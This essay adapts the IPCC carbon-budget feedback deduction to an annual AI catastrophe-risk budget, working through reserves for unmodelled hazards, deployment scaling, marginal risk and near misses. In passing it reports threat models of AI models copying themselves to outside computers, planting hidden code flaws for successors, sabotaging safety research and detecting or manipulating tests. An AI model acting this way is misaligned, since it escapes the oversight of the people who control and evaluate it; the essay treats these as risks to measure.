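Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year and divides that risk into 100 units of 1 in a million. Both figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. The British nuclear limit and the US launch limit are also 1 in 10,000, but they apply to much smaller harms. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A limit of 1 in a million would reduce the whole AI budget to one unit.

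Dividing the ceiling into units is mathematically safe because the chance that at least one of several hazards causes a catastrophe is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the hazards are connected. With 100 independent hazards of one unit each, the combined chance is 99.995 units.

The number of units withheld depends on which carbon budget the government copies:

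| Share copied from | Units withheld | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| SR1.5, 1.5°C, even chance | 17 | 83 |
| SR1.5, 1.5°C, two-thirds chance | 24 | 76 |
| SR1.5, 2°C, even chance | 7 | 93 |
| AR6, 1.5°C, even chance | 2 | 98 |
| AR6, 1.5°C, even chance, warming feedbacks only | 9 | 91 |

The reserve ranges from 2 to 24 units, although the assumptions about AI are the same in every row. The first three rows differ only because SR1.5 subtracted the same 100 GtCO2 from budgets of different sizes. In AR6 the share is small because cooling feedbacks offset most of the warming ones. Without the cooling feedbacks, the deduction would have been about 46 of 520 GtCO2, or 9 units in this example. None of these percentages measures how much risk AI analysts have left out.

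The two reports also differ in how they present the deduction. A government that followed SR1.5 would announce 100 units and mention separately that 17 to 24 were unavailable. Some companies would then plan for all 100, as Carbon Tracker did with the 2018 carbon budget. A government that followed AR6 would announce 98 units, with the reserve already subtracted.

A tonne of CO2 emitted this year permanently reduces the carbon budget, while an annual risk budget resets to 100 units every January. The risks still accumulate for the people exposed to them. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 0.5%. A lifetime limit, such as 0.5% in total, from which each year's risk was subtracted, would be closer to a carbon budget.

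### A reserve that grows with deployment

AR6's deduction equals a rate multiplied by the warming still to come. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a rate multiplied by further deployment. A regulator could measure that deployment as the hours AI systems spend working with access to important computers.

Suppose the reserve is 4 units for every increase equal to today's deployment. A 50% increase then gives the 2 units copied from AR6. Suppose also that the modelled hazards use 30 units today and grow in proportion to deployment:

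| Deployment (today = 1) | Modelled hazards | Reserve | Total | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 45 | 2 | 47 | 53 |
| 2 | 60 | 4 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 90 | 8 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 120 | 12 | 132 | −32 |

Without a reserve, deployment could grow to 3.3 times today's level before the total reached 100 units. With the reserve, it could grow to just under 3.1 times, or about 8% less. A flat reserve of 17 to 24 units would limit it to 2.5 to 2.8 times.

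A reserve that scales with deployment has an advantage over a flat one, because a company that barely expands has to hold back very little. But deployment predicts omitted AI hazards less well than temperature predicts permafrost thaw. Permafrost thaws because the ground warms, while AI hazards depend on a model's capabilities and safeguards as well as on how much it is used. Replacing a model with a more capable one could therefore raise the risk even if the hours of use stayed the same.

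A model can pose risks without being publicly deployed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers "Model 2", which the company used only internally. The main concern is that such a model could tamper with the company's own systems or safety research. A reserve based on customers' use would include nothing for this risk.

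The scaled reserve also assumes a straight line without good reason. A commenter on *Risk Contracts*, a LessWrong post about budgets for the risk of destroying the world, objects that CO2 emissions are easy to measure and roughly linear in their effects, while perceived risk is neither. Climate scientists can explain why warming rises almost linearly with emissions, and they know the range over which it does. Nobody has shown anything similar for AI deployment, so the rate of 4 units could be far too low after a jump in capability.

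### Known hazards and unidentified ones

The feedback deduction covers only some of the processes that scientists have identified. It is therefore a precedent for reserving part of an AI risk budget for hazards that people know about but have not modelled.

One such hazard is criminals using an AI model to attack a power grid. The August report's three threat models, which cover misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, don't describe it, although Koessler and colleagues name cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a risk to public safety. An analyst could list this hazard, collect whatever estimates exist and assign it some units, much as Lowe and Bernie did for permafrost and wetlands.

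Anthropic's treatment of misalignment includes something closer to a reserve. The company describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or planting hidden flaws in code to help its successors. Its formula for total harm has a separate term for pathways outside these eight, which Anthropic judges to be low but gives no number for. The LessWrong author finds the argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of pathways and found these.

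A careful search for hazards is some evidence that few are missing, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often earlier searches missed something. Searches for frontier AI risks may miss many. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of these risks are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts cannot complete the list of events to which they would assign probabilities. It also warns against inferring future risks only from past experience, and proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. This can identify hazards that a reserve can then cover, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

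A reserve for unidentified hazards needs a different basis from the feedback deduction, and one candidate is the record of past omissions. The EU code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the factors a safety margin should take into account. If five annual reviews found, on average, 6 units of risk that the previous year's estimate had missed, a reserve of 6 units would be a reasonable starting point.

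One omission of this kind came to light in 2026. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published a risk report during this period, in February, but disclosed the gap only in August. The hazard and the safeguard were well known, and the mistake was to assume that the safeguard was working everywhere. A few cases like this could justify a reserve for failed safeguards, but they would be little evidence about an entirely new kind of harm.

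Another approach is to multiply estimates instead of subtracting an allowance. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* cites the uncertainty factors of 100 to 1,000 that pharmacologists use, and recommends conservative margins as protection against "unknown unknowns". In the worked example, a factor of 100 would make a one-unit hazard use up the entire budget. Margins that large might be right for a catastrophe, but there would then be no point in dividing the budget into units.

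### Omitted hazards do not cancel out

The deduction in AR6 is small because cooling feedbacks of 80 GtCO2 per degree offset most of the 106 GtCO2 per degree from warming feedbacks. Omitted hazards in an AI risk budget cannot offset each other this way. No hazard has a negative probability, so including another one can only raise the total risk or leave it unchanged. The 2 units copied from AR6 therefore have no justification in an AI budget, even as a rough guess.

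AI can also prevent harm, for example by helping to detect a new disease. Koessler and colleagues count only harm in the risk estimate and consider such benefits when society decides how much risk to accept. A government that expected large benefits might raise its ceiling from 100 units to 120. If it also subtracted those benefits from the reserve, it would count them twice.

The nearest counterpart to a cooling feedback is a cautious assumption elsewhere in the risk model. Suppose analysts' best estimate for the modelled hazards is 50 units, but they allot 60 because they assume that attackers always get past the safeguards. If they also expect 12 units from known but unmodelled hazards, the expected total is 62. They could cover that total by keeping the 60 and withholding only 2 units instead of 12.

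That calculation is sound only while the caution remains in the model. If a later team replaces the 60 with 50, the reserve has to return to 12, just as AR6's deduction changed when the IPCC moved ozone and methane lifetime to another term. A team that did not know about the offset would leave the reserve at 2 and publish a total of 52, 10 units too low. Listing the caution and the omitted hazards separately avoids this mistake.

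An analyst of AI risk might also use the middle value for each omitted hazard, as the IPCC does in its 50% budgets. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a hazard's true risk is 1 unit a year and a 10% chance that it is 50 units. The middle value is 1 unit, but the probability of a catastrophe is the average over both cases, 5.9 units a year. Many AI hazards could have risks like this, probably small but possibly large, so a reserve made up of middle values would be too small.

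### How far observation can check the estimate

Scientists can drill into permafrost, measure its carbon and warm samples in a laboratory. Physics limits how fast heat can reach the ground. Each update also uses observed warming to correct the whole carbon budget.

The absence of a catastrophe does little to correct an estimate of AI risk. A century without one is almost certain if the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and still about 90% likely if the risk is ten times higher. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe under unchanged conditions.

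Short periods without trouble can still rule out frequent failures. In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of dangerous sabotage by one of Anthropic's models was "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against common problems, but three weeks without an incident rule out, with 95% confidence, only incidents that happen more than about once a week.

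This undermines the scaled reserve in the worked example. AR6 can apply its deduction to future warming alone because thermometers have already recorded the effect of past feedbacks. No instrument has measured the omitted risk of today's AI deployment, so setting the reserve to zero at today's level would mean assuming that this risk does not exist. Reserving 4 units for present deployment as well as for each increase would raise the reserve at three times today's level from 8 to 12 units and the total from 98 to 102, which is over the ceiling.

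Near misses provide a better check. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on them and on small-scale harm, and Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate in August. But converting near misses into a probability of catastrophe still requires guessing the chance that one escalates, which is much harder to observe than the number of near misses. If there are 100 near misses a year and 1 in a million would lead to a catastrophe, they use up all 100 units. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, they use 10.

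Unlike frozen soil, AI models may also behave differently during a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that the technology may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Carbon and AI budgets differ less on the feedback deduction itself, because the evidence for its size is also poor. But the deduction is a small part of a carbon budget that is based mostly on better evidence. In an AI budget, the modelled hazards are also very uncertain, so the reserve would be one rough estimate among others.

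### Several developers and one total

CO2 from every emitter adds to one total in the atmosphere. AI risk also depends on everyone's combined actions, as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy, but companies usually assess only their own models. Many consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that their baselines differ.

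Marginal estimates can miss a large shared risk. Suppose criminals could carry out the same attack with any one of five companies' models, and the attack accounts for 20 units of risk. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the other four would remain. The five marginal estimates then add up to zero, although the total risk is 20. *Marginal Risk is BS*, another LessWrong post, makes a related objection: with only three to ten leading developers, one company's share should be only three to ten times smaller than the whole risk. That is true if the companies' risks are similar and add up, but not if they share the same risk, as in the attack example. A budget needs an estimate of the total that includes shared risks, because a reserve cannot make up for leaving them out.

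Companies and regulators also need to agree on who holds the reserve. If a regulator withholds 17 units of a 100-unit budget and every company then withholds 17% of its share, the industry can use only about 69 units. If each side expects the other to hold the reserve, nobody withholds anything. A central reserve is safer because some hazards arise from interactions between different companies' systems and don't fall within any single company's share.

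A company that estimates its own risk has a motive to keep the figure low. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main arguments against risk thresholds, and note that uncertainty in the estimates lets companies reach the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest using outside assessors, or splitting a hazard into steps and asking different people about each. The IPCC had no comparable interest in a small feedback deduction, because it had no product whose sale depended on the result.

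A common reserve for all unmodelled hazards could strengthen a company's incentive to leave hazards unmodelled, because studying one might use up some of the company's own units. A regulator could reverse this incentive by deducting a deliberately high default amount from the company's budget for each known but unmodelled hazard. The company would then have a reason to study the hazard and show that the true figure was lower, although someone independent would still have to check its work.

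### The case for an explicit number

Despite these differences, there is a good argument for withholding part of the budget. Having no reserve amounts to setting the allowance for omitted hazards at zero, as AR5 did for feedbacks. SR1.5's allowance of 100 GtCO2 was crude, but it gave the IPCC an explicit figure to revise three years later.

Publishing a number also exposes the reasoning to criticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects disaster to be the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI, challenges companies to publicly quantify their beliefs about risk. It predicts in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that these beliefs would turn out to be poorly justified. Someone who expects them to be well justified has just as much reason to want the figures.

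Outsiders can criticise verbal ratings too, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did when it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". But two reviewers can both reject a verbal rating without knowing whether they disagree with each other. With a reserve of 5 units, one could argue for 10 and the other for 50, and readers would see how far apart they were.

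People could trust the number too much. A government might see a reserve of 2 units and conclude that the omitted hazards are small, even though the figure came from a calculation about aerosols and frozen soil. Koessler and colleagues think that risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide on their own whether a company may release a model. They recommend using the estimates to inform that decision and to help set capability thresholds. A reserve should be used in the same way. Stating one is better than implicitly assuming zero, as long as nobody treats the remaining 98 units as a safe amount to use.

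### Which rules carry over

Much of the bookkeeping behind the carbon deduction transfers to AI, though the size of the deduction does not. The reserve should have its own line in the budget, with a list of the hazards it covers. In AR6, readers can see how much of the deduction comes from permafrost, wetlands and aerosols. An AI reserve of 12 units could similarly consist of 5 for attacks on infrastructure, 4 for unexpected interactions between AI systems and 3 for safeguards that fail unnoticed. Units for unidentified hazards should have a separate line because they are based on a different kind of evidence.

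The publisher should say whether the reserve is a central estimate or a margin, which SR1.5 left unclear. In an AI budget, the central estimate would be the expected risk from omitted hazards, and a margin would be an extra amount in case that estimate is too low. A developer that follows the EU code must already include a margin for the risks it has identified, so a regulator would need to check that the reserve doesn't duplicate that margin.

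Every budget should state its date, its scope and whether the headline figure already includes the reserve. These details are easily lost. For example, the carbon page of the Delegation Risk Framework gives the remaining budget for 1.5°C as about 400 GtCO2 from 2023, but that is AR6's figure for a two-thirds chance from the start of 2020. By 2023, people had emitted more than 100 GtCO2 of it. An AI risk budget should likewise state which models and which year it covers, and what counts as a catastrophe.

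Reserves should be stated in units of probability, alongside the rate and the assumed deployment, because the size of a percentage reserve changes whenever the total does. If the government in the example cut its ceiling from 100 units to 50, a 12% reserve would fall from 12 units to 6, even though the omitted hazards would be just as dangerous.

When analysts model a hazard for the first time, they have to remove its allowance from the reserve, just as the permafrost allowance must be removed from the feedback deduction once climate models include permafrost. Suppose the reserve is 12 units, including 5 for attacks on infrastructure, and analysts then model those attacks and estimate their risk at 8 units. The modelled total rises by 8 and the reserve falls by 5, to 7. Keeping the reserve at 12 would count 5 units twice, and removing the whole reserve would leave out the other 7.

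Finally, the reserve needs a timetable for revision and a public record of the reasons. The IPCC took three years to replace its first allowance, and the annual carbon updates still use the 2021 rate. That pace would be too slow for AI. The EU code requires companies to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner after events such as a serious incident, and to log how and why they changed them. Anthropic revised its own policy five times between February and July 2026, counting the rewrite in February. A reserve could follow the same schedule, and its record could show how much of each change came from new evidence, new deployment and hazards moved to another budget line.
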